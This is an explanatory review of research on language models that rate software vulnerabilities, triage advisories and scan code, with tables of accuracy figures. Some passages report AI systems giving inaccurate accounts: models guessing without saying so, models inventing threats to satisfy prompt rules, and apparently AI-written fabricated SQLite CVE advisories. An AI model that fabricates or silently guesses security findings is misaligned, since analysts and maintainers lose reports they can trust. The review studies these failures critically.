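### Six models on 31,000 flaws

Jafarikhah and colleagues (December 2025) ran a version of this procedure on more than 31,000 flaws published from 2019 onward. They prompted the model to act as a cybersecurity expert and return the eight judgments in a fixed format. They first tried prompts with zero, two, five and ten worked examples on 6,000 of the flaws, then used two examples from then on because that worked best. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero.

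The table compares GPT-5 with five other models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B) and with a program that always gives the most common answer. The last column is the share of that program's errors that GPT-5 eliminated. For attack complexity, the program was wrong on 16.15 percent of flaws and GPT-5 on 15.34 percent, a reduction of 5 percent.

| Judgment | Most common answer | GPT-5 | Other five models | Errors eliminated by GPT-5 |
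|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% | 77.7–81.9% | 5% |
| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% | 69.5–76.1% | 27% |
| Privileges required | 49.5% | 71.6% | 58.5–69.7% | 44% |
| Availability | 39.7% | 68.0% | 51.1–66.1% | 47% |
| Attack vector | 72.7% | 88.0% | 79.0–89.4% | 56% |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 76.1% | 56.5–74.0% | 56% |
| Integrity | 37.3% | 78.1% | 55.7–75.4% | 65% |
| User interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% | 75.2–87.9% | 70% |

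The other five models would all have done better on attack complexity by answering "low" every time, but GPT-5 scored more than twice the baseline on integrity.

Averaged over the eight judgments, GPT-5 was right 79.0 percent of the time, Gemini 76.7, GPT-4o 73.7, Grok 72.6, DeepSeek 66.4 and Llama 65.8. (The paper's summary line lists Grok at 66.4, which repeats DeepSeek's figure and doesn't fit Grok's own results.) If GPT-5's errors on different judgments were independent, it would get the entire vector right for only about 15 percent of flaws. The true figure is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster on poorly described flaws.

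In many of the wrong answers, the models confused two particular options, such as "low" and "none" for privileges or "low" and "high" for confidentiality. They often answered that no user interaction was needed when, according to the reference, it was, and chose "network" for attacks labeled local in the reference.

Combining several models doesn't help much, because they tend to misjudge the same flaws. All six were wrong about availability on 28.7 percent of flaws, so even a perfect method of choosing among their answers couldn't exceed 71.3 percent accuracy. (The study reports that all six were wrong about attack complexity on 17.9 percent, which must be a mistake, since GPT-5 alone was wrong less often than that.) Jafarikhah and colleagues trained statistical classifiers to combine the six answers, using 80 percent of the flaws for training and the rest for testing. The combination averaged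 79.5 percent accuracy, compared with 78.6 percent for GPT-5 alone. Accuracy improved by 3.1 points on scope and 1.0 on attack vector, but no other judgment improved by a full point.

Running six models would be hard to justify for one point of accuracy, and even that gain may not come from pooling the models' knowledge. The classifiers were trained on the reference ratings for about 25,000 flaws, so they could learn how raters usually treat scope, which the models could not learn from two examples.

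GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest model in these results, and newer models may well do better. How much better depends on why the 2025 models made mistakes, because a stronger model can apply FIRST's definitions more carefully but would still lack any facts the description leaves out.

### What a short description settles

CVE-2025-3484 shows how little a description may settle. It appears in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of the tests that researchers use to compare language models on cybersecurity. The description's central statement is that remote attackers can execute arbitrary code without authentication. Taken alone, that statement supports the eight judgments to very different degrees:

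| Judgment | What the statement supports |
|---|---|
| Privileges required | None, because the attacker needs no authentication |
| Attack vector | Probably Network, because the attacker is "remote" |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Probably High for all three, unless the software runs with few privileges |
| Attack complexity | Nothing directly; Low if no special conditions apply |
| User interaction | Nothing; a victim may or may not have to open something |
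| Scope | Nothing; Unchanged if the damage stays within one security boundary |

The Zero Day Initiative, the numbering authority for this flaw, judged that no user interaction was needed and scored it 9.8. The score would be 8.8 if a victim had to act, and 7.5 if the attack were also complex. All three scores are consistent with the statement.

One benchmark's answer key rated a vulnerability "local" with "user interaction required", which gives a score of 7.8. Most of the models in the audit answered with the 9.8 vector, so the benchmark marked them wrong. The audit concluded that the key was at fault, because the NVD and the Zero Day Initiative both use "network". However, a description that says "remote" doesn't always mean a network attack. FIRST counts a malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat as a local attack, however far away the sender is, so the key's answer would suit a flaw that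 works through a file the victim opens.

The NVD recommends assuming the worst when information is missing. Sanvito and colleagues applied this rule by letting models answer "don't know" and converting that answer to the most severe option. GPT-4o, even when given worked examples, answered "don't know" for only about 1 percent of judgments, and Llama never did. When GPT-4o gave that answer, the most severe option matched the NVD 55 percent of the time. Since descriptions often omit facts that a vector requires, the rarity of "don't know" suggests that the models were guessing without indicating it. One remedy is to ask the model to quote the words that support each judgment, so that an analyst can see which judgments have no support.

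Assuming the worst for every judgment would be useless as a scoring method. It matched 59.5 percent of the NVD's judgments, but it rated every flaw Critical, which was the right tier for only 17 percent of them.

Jafarikhah and colleagues found no strong correlation between scoring accuracy and description length, and almost none between accuracy and the number of products and organizations named. They also asked GPT-4o to explain a small sample of its mistakes. Its answers cited missing facts about privileges, user actions and configuration, and vague phrases such as "arguments can be provided". A model's explanation of its own error is weak evidence of the cause, but other results also support these explanations.

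The best such evidence comes from comparing two judgments in the AutoCVSS results. GPT-4o with worked examples and two classifiers trained on NVD ratings all scored between 85 and 86 percent on privileges required, the lowest result for each, and between 95 and 98 percent on scope. Scope is largely a matter of convention, which a system can learn from examples of the NVD's work. The privileges an attacker needs depend on the particular software, and if the description omits them, ratings of other flaws can't fully make up for the missing information.

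Extra context therefore has to be about the flaw itself. Marchiori and colleagues found that adding a description of the general type of weakness made the results worse. A full bug report is more specific, but it also includes an account of the attack, which can mislead a model. *Narratives Mislead* documents consistent misjudgments in a set of 240 such reports whose vectors the vendor had validated. In the same study, rewriting four reports without the exploit helped with some but not others.

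Sometimes a description leaves out a fact because nobody knows it yet. *VulStamp* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CVE-2021-45046, which was first scored 3.7. The score rose to 9.0 after analysts discovered that attackers could use the vulnerability to run code remotely. A model that scored the early description at 3.7 would have matched the reference score at the time, so a team should rescore a vulnerability whenever its description changes.

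### Worked examples, rules and trained classifiers

Sanvito and colleagues also tested how much a model gains from seeing flaws that analysts have already rated. They collected about 27,000 NVD records from January 2023 to April 2024 and set aside a fifth for testing. For each test flaw, software searched the remaining records for the 24 most similar descriptions and added them to the prompt with their ratings. They compared this method with small text classifiers trained on the same records, then repeated the test with only about 2,100 records. Finally, they tried CVSS version 4.0, for which they had only 38 rated flaws, all used for testing.

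| Rated flaws available | Always most severe | Best trained classifier | Best language model, no examples | GPT-4o, 24 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 27,000 (version 3.1) | 59.5% | 92.9% | 84.6% | 91.5% |
| About 2,100 (version 3.1) | 60.0% | 92.1% | 84.3% | 90.9% |
| None for training (version 4.0) | 56.0% | – | 78.0% | – |

With similar examples in the prompt, GPT-4o rose from 75.7 to 91.5 percent, and its average score error fell from 1.32 to 0.61 points. This put 77 percent of flaws in the right tier. Jafarikhah and colleagues had found no benefit beyond two examples, so the gain probably comes from the examples' similarity to the flaw and not just their number.

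Some of this gain may not carry over to new flaws. Sanvito and colleagues tested for memorization with 875 flaws whose ratings came out after the models' training data ended, and GPT-4o still got 90.9 percent. But this test doesn't rule out help from near-duplicates, which could be among a test flaw's 24 examples because they split the records at random. A security team can retrieve a near-duplicate only if someone has already rated it, which will happen less often now that NIST rates fewer flaws.

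One of the three trained classifiers, ModernBERT, did slightly better than GPT-4o in both version 3.1 tests, though it is a much smaller model with about 150 million parameters. The other two did worse than GPT-4o when only about 2,100 records were available. Sanvito and colleagues argue that language models still help when ratings are scarce, because a hybrid that used the best method for each judgment reached 92.2 percent. The case for the hybrid is weak, because the best classifier alone reached 92.1 percent with a smaller score error (0.63 against 0.68). The researchers also chose the method for each judgment using the same test results, which favors the hybrid.

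Version 4.0 had too few ratings to train a classifier, so the only options tested were language models and a baseline that always chose the most severe rating. With FIRST's definitions in its prompt, o3-mini got the most judgments right, 78.0 percent, but its scores were off by 2.10 points on average, hardly better than the baseline's 2.31. DeepSeek-R1, with a shorter prompt, got only 62.7 percent right, but its average error was 1.09 points. The formula gives some judgments far more weight than others, so anyone who will use the score should measure its error directly. The test covered only 38 flaws, so none of these figures is precise.

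In the same tests, including the official definitions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 54.8 to 69.1 percent under version 4.0. But under version 3.1, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy slightly and o3-mini's from 80.4 to 76.7 percent. The models had probably seen plenty of text about version 3.1 in training but little about 4.0, which came out around the time their training data ended.

Step-by-step rules may help more than definitions. Mirtaheri, Majd and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Driven Large Language Models for Automating CVSS Score Prediction*, wrote a tree of questions for each judgment, such as whether an attacker can attack remotely. They had security experts review the trees, then turned each path into a plain instruction. Under one instruction, the model should answer "physical" if the attack requires physical access, such as through a USB port. With these rules in the prompt, GPT-4o's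 average accuracy rose from 59.4 to 82.6 percent, and DeepSeek's from 47.8 to 78.3 percent.

The size of that gain depends partly on a weak starting point. Mirtaheri and colleagues used 100 descriptions for each judgment and balanced them across the possible answers. If that means equal numbers of each, guessing would get 50 percent on scope and 33 percent on integrity. GPT-4o with the plain prompt got 42 and 37 percent, so it was doing no better than chance. In Jafarikhah's much larger but unbalanced sample, the same model got 73 and 70 percent. The rules raised scope to 70 percent and integrity to 74, and a different plain prompt might have left less room for improvement. The researchers also refined their rules against real NVD ratings and don't report keeping those flaws out of the test. (One of their averages is wrong too: they give 81.1 percent for GPT-4.1-Nano with the rules, but its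 eight results average 74.0.)

Rules also have to agree with the standard. The instruction for "network" covers attacks made remotely "without prior access". A model that follows this literally will consistently exclude flaws that a logged-in user can exploit over the internet, which FIRST scores as network attacks with low privileges required.

Another approach is to divide the judgments between two kinds of system. Marchiori and colleagues compared seven language models with classifiers that work from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The language models did better on attack vector and attack complexity, and the classifiers did better on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The two groups were tested on different flaws, so some of the difference may come from the samples. But Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities*,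 reached a similar division from their own measurements. They give the four judgments about ease of attack to a language model, and scope and the three impacts to a small trained classifier. They argue that clues about how an attack works are scattered through a report and often only implied, while impact tends to appear in stock phrases that a classifier can learn.

### Early reports and source code

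Most of these tests use finished descriptions from public databases, but the people who most need a quick rating have to work from messier text. Ma and colleagues collected 5,581 early public reports, such as posts to bug trackers and mailing lists, and matched them to the scores that the NVD later published. A classifier trained on NVD descriptions was off by an average of 0.89 points on NVD descriptions and 1.31 points on the early reports. Accuracy measured on finished descriptions therefore overstates how well a system will do when a flaw is first reported.

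Their own system removes irrelevant reports and sentences before it rates severity. On 851 test reports, its average error was 0.72 points, and the reports appeared an average of 38 days before the official score. The classifier it beat was trained only on finished descriptions, so part of the improvement must come from designing and tuning the system for early reports.

Developers who find a flaw in their own program may have only the code, with no written description. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues at Cisco and William & Mary, 2026) tested whether models could score short pieces of vulnerable C and C++ code. Companies often can't send private code to an outside service, so the researchers focused on small models that run on a company's own machines and used GPT-4o-mini for comparison. They asked the models for the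 score directly, without the eight judgments.

The study's results don't support its conclusion that a small model, CodeLlama 7B, performs acceptably. The study reports mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and true scores. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest error, 3.08, when given three examples and told to return only a number. The true scores in that test had a standard deviation of 1.79, so a program that gave every flaw the average score would have had an error of 1.79², or 3.20. GPT-4o-mini did only slightly better than that, and CodeLlama 7B's lowest error in the same set of tests was 5.86, about 1.8 times the program's. GPT-4o-mini also almost never rated a flaw Critical.

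The models performed poorly in this setup, but that doesn't show that code is a poor basis for scoring. The snippets were at most 300 characters long, too short to show where the input comes from or who can reach the function. The models were also small or old, and the study didn't test having them reason before answering.

Shen and colleagues built VulStamp, which uses program analysis to pick out the lines connected to risky operations. GPT-3.5 then writes a short report on how an attacker could exploit them, what damage would follow and how far it would spread. A smaller model trained on such reports and code assigns the severity tier. On flaws published after its training data, VulStamp had an F1 of 37.1 percent, compared with 28.3 for DeepSeek-R1 and 27.1 for GPT-3.5 working directly from code. Without the written reports, VulStamp's F1 fell to 27.5, so most of its advantage depended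 on them. The full system correctly rated only 32.4 percent of the flaws in each tier on average, while a program that put every flaw in the same tier would average 25 percent.

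## Sorting advisories by urgency

A severity score doesn't establish whether a reported flaw is real, whether it affects an organization's own systems, or whether anyone is exploiting it. A triage team has to check all three, and checking them in that order is fastest because a report that fails either of the first two checks needs no more work. The team then decides what to do and how soon.

### Is the report real?

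In late July 2026, a new account on the code-hosting site GitHub published 55 advisories, many of them about SQLite, a database engine built into many other programs. The NVD listed several of the reported SQLite flaws as Critical, as did CISA's enrichment. The security company JFrog then looked at the code. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, reports that 54 of the 55 advisories were fabricated and that the other described a real bug with unverified details.

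JFrog's researchers compared six of the SQLite records with the source code of the versions named in them. They also compiled those versions with a tool that detects memory errors and ran the attack code from each advisory. None of the code caused a crash, and some of it wasn't valid SQL.

| Record | Listed score | What the source code showed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | The developers added the function at fault in 2025, long after the affected version |
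| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | The release that supposedly fixed the flaw made no change to the file in question |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | The cited lines are a comment and an unrelated memory allocation |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | The affected version doesn't contain the function at fault |
| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | The cited lines are 3555 and 3575 of a file with 2,706 lines |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | The function exists but takes different arguments |

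A language model could have made every CVSS judgment correctly when scoring these descriptions, because the flaws they describe would be severe if they existed. Rescoring doesn't help either. Red Hat lowered its score for CVE-2026-51302 from 10.0 to 7.6 by the next day, but the right response was to delete the record.

Berger blames the process, which lets almost anyone submit a flaw and propose a score through MITRE's public form, with no later step that requires anyone to reproduce the bug. Coopersmith (2026) reports in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE appeared to reject the whole batch on the day JFrog published its analysis. The evidence that AI wrote the advisories rests partly on an AI-text detector, which can be wrong, so it is weaker than the evidence that the flaws are fictional.

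AI also helped expose the batch. Richard Hipp, who created SQLite, wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that the software company SUSE had run many of the records through Claude, which classified them as fabricated. A short script can do some of the checks without a language model, such as testing whether a named function exists in the affected version and whether the file is long enough to contain the cited lines.

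Other warning signs are less reliable. Berger suggests looking for confirmation on the maintainer's own security page and for a link to the code change that fixed the flaw. But maintainers often fix real flaws without announcing them, according to research summarized in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), so a missing announcement justifies checking the code but not discarding the report. The same survey argues that the hard part of triage is now deciding whether a well-written report describes an actual vulnerability, rather than spotting bad reports.

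A scan of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports that. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, describes it in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The scan used Anthropic's Mythos model on about 178,000 lines of curl's code, and the resulting report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After some hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were behavior that curl's documentation already described and one was an ordinary bug.

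A larger test followed in November. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg gives the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| curl's verdict | Mythos scan, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug, or simply wrong | 3 | 4 |
| **Total claimed** | **5** | **45** |

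In November, 41 of the 45 reports (91 percent) identified a real problem, but only 11 percent identified a vulnerability. The scanner was good at finding defects but judged poorly whether they mattered for security. One report had the issue backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the flaw it described. The 11 percent figure is low partly because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. About 43 percent of the other reports curl received in 2026 were ordinary bugs, compared with 80 percent of these.

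curl can't respond by ignoring such reports. The same scanner separately found a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine, and Stenberg calls it one of curl's worst in a long time. Meanwhile the volume keeps growing. In May the project was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, according to his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

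Stenberg also writes that invented reports have practically disappeared at curl since the spring. This is compatible with the SQLite case in July, because reports to curl go to maintainers who will read the code, and the author of the SQLite advisories bypassed SQLite's maintainers.

Anthropic's public ledger of its findings covers many more projects. By September 2026 it contained 2,736 findings, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Of these, maintainers had fixed 202, 245 had been withdrawn, and 2,096 were with maintainers but not yet fixed. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4 percent of its findings are true positives. These counts can't confirm or refute the claim, because withdrawing a bad finding may take less time than fixing a good one. The true-positive rate also depends on whether the term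 covers any real defect or only real vulnerabilities. By the first definition, curl's November results match Anthropic's figure almost exactly, but by the second they fall far short.

### Does it affect this organization?

An organization can drop an advisory if it doesn't run the affected version. Ordinary software can check this against an inventory if the inventory and the advisory's version range are accurate. It is harder to find out whether an attacker could reach the vulnerable component and what the organization would lose if one did. Those facts are usually scattered across network plans, policies and staff members' memories, but a language model can use them if somebody writes them down.

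Unal and Celiktas (2026), in *Automating Cyber Risk Assessment With Public LLMs*, tested this on fifteen scenarios. Twelve were based on documented incidents and cases, including the attacks on SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, and the other three placed one flaw in different organizations. For each scenario, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash read a vulnerability report and a profile of the affected system, then chose options from a fixed list of factors, 19 for likelihood and 12 for impact. Code turned the choices into a score using weights from a survey of 101 security professionals:

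Risk = 10 × (weighted likelihood + weighted impact) / 2

Ten senior analysts with an average of twelve years' experience scored the same scenarios with the same list. The researchers ran each model ten times per scenario in November 2025 and compared its average score with the analysts' median.

| Comparison with the analysts' median | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores | 0.97 | 0.94 |
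| Correlation of rank order | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Mean absolute error, in points out of 10 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Signed error | −0.15 | +0.56 |

The analysts took about six minutes per scenario and the models less than four seconds. The agreement is impressive, but the design made it easier to achieve. Everyone used the same definitions and weights, so they had less room to differ than analysts have at work. The outcomes of the famous incidents were also public, so the models' training data probably included them, and the analysts may have known them too. The study shows that the two models could fill in a detailed form much as experts do, but not that either the models or the experts were right about the risk.

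The three scenarios that share a flaw, Log4Shell, are more informative about context. Log4Shell is a 2021 flaw with a CVSS score of 10.0 in a widely used logging library. Unal and Celiktas then added three variants of the payment-portal scenario, two of which appear in the table.

| Where the flaw was | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Offline PC used to draft kitchen menus | 2.8 | 5.4 |
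| Large company's payment portal | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| Gateway to a regional power network | about 9 | about 9 |
| Payment portal, but the scanner had flagged a harmless log file | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Payment portal behind a firewall set to block the attack | 6.1 | 6.3 |

The scores change in sensible directions, except that the payment portal and the power gateway get the same score, so an organization that owned both couldn't use the scores to decide which to fix first.

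Much of the movement came from the prompt, which included rules for special cases, such as how to treat a machine with no network connection. When Unal and Celiktas removed the rules, both models left the offline server and the false alarm at around 8.6 because they still judged them by the flaw's technical severity. In the fifteen main scenarios, however, removing the rules brought the models' scores closer to the analysts'. GPT-4o's average error fell from 0.61 to 0.40 points and Gemini's from 0.65 to 0.49. Unal and Celiktas regard the larger error as a trade-off for enforcing policy consistently. They may be right, but the larger error also suggests that the rules were too blunt for ordinary cases, and a team could apply them only where the inventory records that a machine is offline.

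Organizations may not want to send this context to an outside AI service, because a description of which systems are exposed and what protects them is useful to an attacker. Unal and Celiktas recommend anonymizing the description or running a model in-house.

### Is anyone exploiting it?

For known attacks, sorting advisories by urgency mostly means checking the KEV catalog and databases of exploit code. A model can help by searching for recent reports of attacks and linking to them so that an analyst can check the sources.

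Predicting future attacks is a different task, for which EPSS is the main benchmark. Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, reviewed 23 studies published between 2024 and 2026 and judged language models "competitive but not decisive" against EPSS. They did not pool the results because the studies used different data, time periods and measures. Most of the studies measured only how well a model separated exploited flaws from the rest, and few tested whether its probabilities were accurate.

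For a team with limited time, the useful measure of a ranking is how many exploited flaws appear near the top. Suppose a team has 1,000 advisories and can deal with 100 of them this month. If attackers exploit 1.4 percent of them, the rate VulnCheck estimates, 14 matter most. A random choice of 100 would include one or two of those 14. A ranking that put ten of them in the first 100 would catch 71 percent of the exploited flaws, even though the other 90 were never attacked. A fair comparison would have EPSS and the model rank the same flaws on the same day, then count attacks over the same 30 days.

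In *A temporal paradox in software vulnerability prioritization* (2026), Al Haddad and others found that models could do better on flaws published after their training cutoff than on older ones. The opposite would be expected, since a model may remember which older flaws attackers used. Ullah and colleagues take this as a sign that the mix of flaws had changed. Whatever the cause, a model's score in one period is a poor predictor of its score in the next.

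As more vulnerabilities are reported, the share that attackers exploit may also be changing. The security company Truesec observes that reported vulnerabilities are rising without a matching rise in those known to be exploited. If that continues, the exploited share will shrink, and the same ranking method will produce more false alarms for each exploited vulnerability it catches. VulnCheck, however, finds the share stable, which would mean that exploited vulnerabilities are increasing along with the rest. The two companies may be counting from different lists.

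### Choosing the action

SSVC turns the answers into an action. The largest test of language models on SSVC is *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025). It used 384 real vulnerabilities for which CISA had published SSVC information, and four models: ChatGPT 4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini Flash 1.5 and DeepSeek R1. The models date from 2024 or January 2025, and the researchers chose them partly because they were cheap. They gave each model every vulnerability in twelve styles of prompt and three imaginary organizations, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 165,888 queries.

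The models answered SSVC's four questions, or "decision points", and could reply "unknown". Code then followed the decision tree to an action. The table gives each model's best F1 score on each question across the twelve prompt styles.

| Decision point | Possible answers | Gemini | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | None; public exploit; active | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
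| Automatable | No; yes | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Technical impact | Partial; total | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Mission and well-being | Low; medium; high | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

These figures slightly overstate the models' performance, because the best prompt was chosen using the same flaws it was scored on. No single prompt worked best for every question. Prompts with worked examples usually did best on exploitation, where ChatGPT's score rose from 0.16 with a plain prompt to 0.63 with examples that showed the reasoning. But the same change lowered Gemini's score on technical impact from 0.64 to 0.53.

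The mission scores need particular care because CISA doesn't publish answers to the mission question, so the researchers had to simulate them. They told the models to assume they worked for a country's only power company, a supermarket chain or a small town's leisure center, and set the correct answers to high, medium and low respectively. Every flaw in the power company therefore counted as high, although a real analyst would want to know whether it affected the turbine controls or the canteen's website.

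Each model produced 41,472 outcomes. Al Haddad and colleagues compared these with the actions that the tree gave for CISA's answers and the simulated mission levels. (The counts below come from the study's appendix, since its introduction assigns some of them to the wrong models.)

| Model | Correct | Over-rated | Under-rated | Unknown or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 22,192 (53.5%) | 7,709 (18.6%) | 5,113 (12.3%) | 6,458 (15.6%) |
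| ChatGPT 4o-mini | 11,435 (27.6%) | 18,015 (43.4%) | 1,868 (4.5%) | 10,154 (24.5%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 8,901 (21.5%) | 11,894 (28.7%) | 1,001 (2.4%) | 19,676 (47.4%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7,755 (18.7%) | 26,590 (64.1%) | 810 (2.0%) | 6,317 (15.2%) |

All four models over-rated urgency more often than they under-rated it, perhaps because their training text focuses on serious flaws. Gemini was the most accurate but also under-rated urgency most often. DeepSeek's total was low partly because it gave no usable outcome in nearly half the cases. When it gave one, it was right 41 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for Gemini.

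About 79 percent of the reference outcomes were Track, the least urgent action. A program that always answered "Track" would have beaten every model on accuracy but missed every emergency. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was between 0.06 and 0.10 for all four models in the power company's case, barely better than chance. With partial credit for near misses, DeepSeek did best and was the only model to reach "fair" agreement. If that calculation left out its unanswered cases, the figure describes only the flaws for which it gave an answer.

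The study's counts also show how little the models used the description of the organization. Each flaw appeared 36 times per organization, so dividing by 36 gives the average number of the 384 flaws that received the most urgent action, Act:

| Flaws marked Act, out of 384 | Leisure center | Supermarket chain | Power company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Gemini | 13 | 24 | 24 |
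| DeepSeek | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| ChatGPT | 163 | 170 | 163 |
| Claude | 240 | 237 | 237 |

Under Claude's advice, the leisure center would have treated 240 flaws as emergencies, slightly more than the power company would have. Newer models would probably distinguish between the two employers, but no model can identify which of an employer's systems matter from a one-sentence description.

Evidence from working triage teams is thinner. Ullah and colleagues found no controlled study that compared models with analysts on the decisions the analysts made, or that tested whether a model's explanations changed those decisions. One system in their review, POLAR, reportedly improved on manual triage. *Narratives Mislead* uses real bug-bounty reports, but it tests severity ratings, not the choice of action. The best prompt put 49.6 percent of reports in the right tier, about ten points better than always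 answering "Medium", and the best specially trained model reached 56.3 percent. The study warns that systematic inflation reorders the queue. Uneven inflation can do this by moving a minor flaw above a serious one, but adding the same amount to every score would leave the order unchanged.

A team that uses a model for SSVC could let it choose the action directly. Al Haddad and colleagues decided against this so that analysts could trace each action to four answers and the model couldn't fall back on a memorized outcome. They didn't test the alternative, but their argument is good. An analyst who disagrees with "Act" can see which of the four answers they dispute, and an organization that changes its policy can edit the decision tree without changing the model.

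Unal and Celiktas found another reason to keep judgment and policy separate. In an early version of their system, they put rules such as "if context is missing, choose High" in the answer format, and the models began to invent threats to satisfy the rules. They moved the rules to a separate part of the prompt, but the models still had to follow them, which is less reliable than having code apply them.

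A fixed tree ignores anything outside its four questions, such as a patch that would take a hospital's scanners offline for a day. The model can include such facts in a note for the analyst without changing the result. A tree also can't correct wrong answers to its questions. Al Haddad and colleagues' code followed the tree correctly every time, but most of the outcomes were still wrong or missing.

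The better remedy is to ask the model fewer questions. A lookup can often answer the exploitation question, which is also the one the models answered best. The organization can decide each system's mission level once and store it in its inventory. CISA already publishes answers to the other two questions for many flaws, so the model only needs to answer them for the rest. A person can then check every advisory rated "Act" before anyone is called in at night. The power company would have had 16 to check with the reference answers and 237 with Claude's.

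## Checking that the same flaw gets the same rating each time

A decision tree always turns the same four answers into the same action, but a language model's answers about the same flaw can change from one run to the next, after a harmless rewording of the prompt, or when the provider replaces the model with a newer version. A single response can also be internally inconsistent, for example when the score doesn't follow from the vector. Each of these problems needs its own test because the causes and remedies differ.

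### Repeated runs

To test whether a model rates a flaw the same way each time, a tester gives it the same prompt several times, each in a new session, and compares the vectors as well as the scores.

The simplest statistic is the share of flaws on which all the runs agree. *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* (2026) used two sets of code and had each model name the type of weakness in each piece three times. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was the most consistent, with full agreement on 82 percent of the first set. The much smaller DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B was the least consistent, with 8 percent on the second set, where every model did worse. Counting cases where at least two of the three runs agreed raised the figures by an average of 24 percentage points on the first set and 36 on the second, so readers need to know which count a study used.

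Full agreement tends to fall as the number of runs grows, but average agreement between pairs of runs doesn't. For severity tiers, Krippendorff's alpha is better still. Like weighted kappa, it corrects for chance agreement and can penalize larger disagreements more, but it works for any number of runs.

Most of the recent evidence from repeated runs comes from models searching code for flaws rather than rating flaws already described. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python image library, with gpt-5-mini produced between 125 and 147 findings each. Only 56 of the 243 different findings appeared in every scan.

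In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript applications. They work for Snyk, a vendor whose code scanner supplied the reference findings. When a model reported something that Snyk's scanner had also found, it usually did so in all five runs (134 of 158 findings). Of the 161 findings that the scanner hadn't reported, only 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 appeared just once.

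*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) suggests that models don't always find the same real flaws from one run to the next. Of the confirmed vulnerabilities that a model found in either of two runs, 35 to 83 percent appeared in both, depending on the model. Snyk's applications were tiny, which probably made their real flaws easier to find every time.

In 2026, eleven experts at Tenable, another vendor, spent more than 500 hours testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, identical prompts gave different issue counts and severity rankings, with "as much as a 30% run-to-run variance". Tenable doesn't explain how it calculated the 30 percent or how many runs it compared. It also sells security-scanning products and concludes that traditional scanners should remain the core of a security program. Its report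 of variation is credible, since other experiments found similar variation in findings, but the 30 percent figure is too vague to use as an error rate.

A model's results should vary less when it rates a written description than when it searches code, because rating involves only eight questions with a few options each. This expected difference is a reason to measure the consistency of ratings separately, but it doesn't establish that the ratings are stable.

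### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

People often suggest setting the model's temperature to zero. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability before one is chosen. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which removes deliberate randomness from the choice.

The probabilities themselves can still vary slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. If a computer kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, because each 0.4 would be rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a provider's server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds the numbers.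 The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is.

Usually the difference is too small to matter. But if "none" and "low" are almost equally likely answers for privileges required, a tiny change can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the new token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of requests to OpenAI's service with the random seed fixed. The outputs diverged rarely, and only at a few positions in the text.

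Engineers can remove this variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes server software that gives identical output whatever the batch size, but runs more slowly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that calculating with more digits also removes most of the variation. A team that runs an open model on its own machines can use either method, but a customer of a hosted service depends on the provider to do so.

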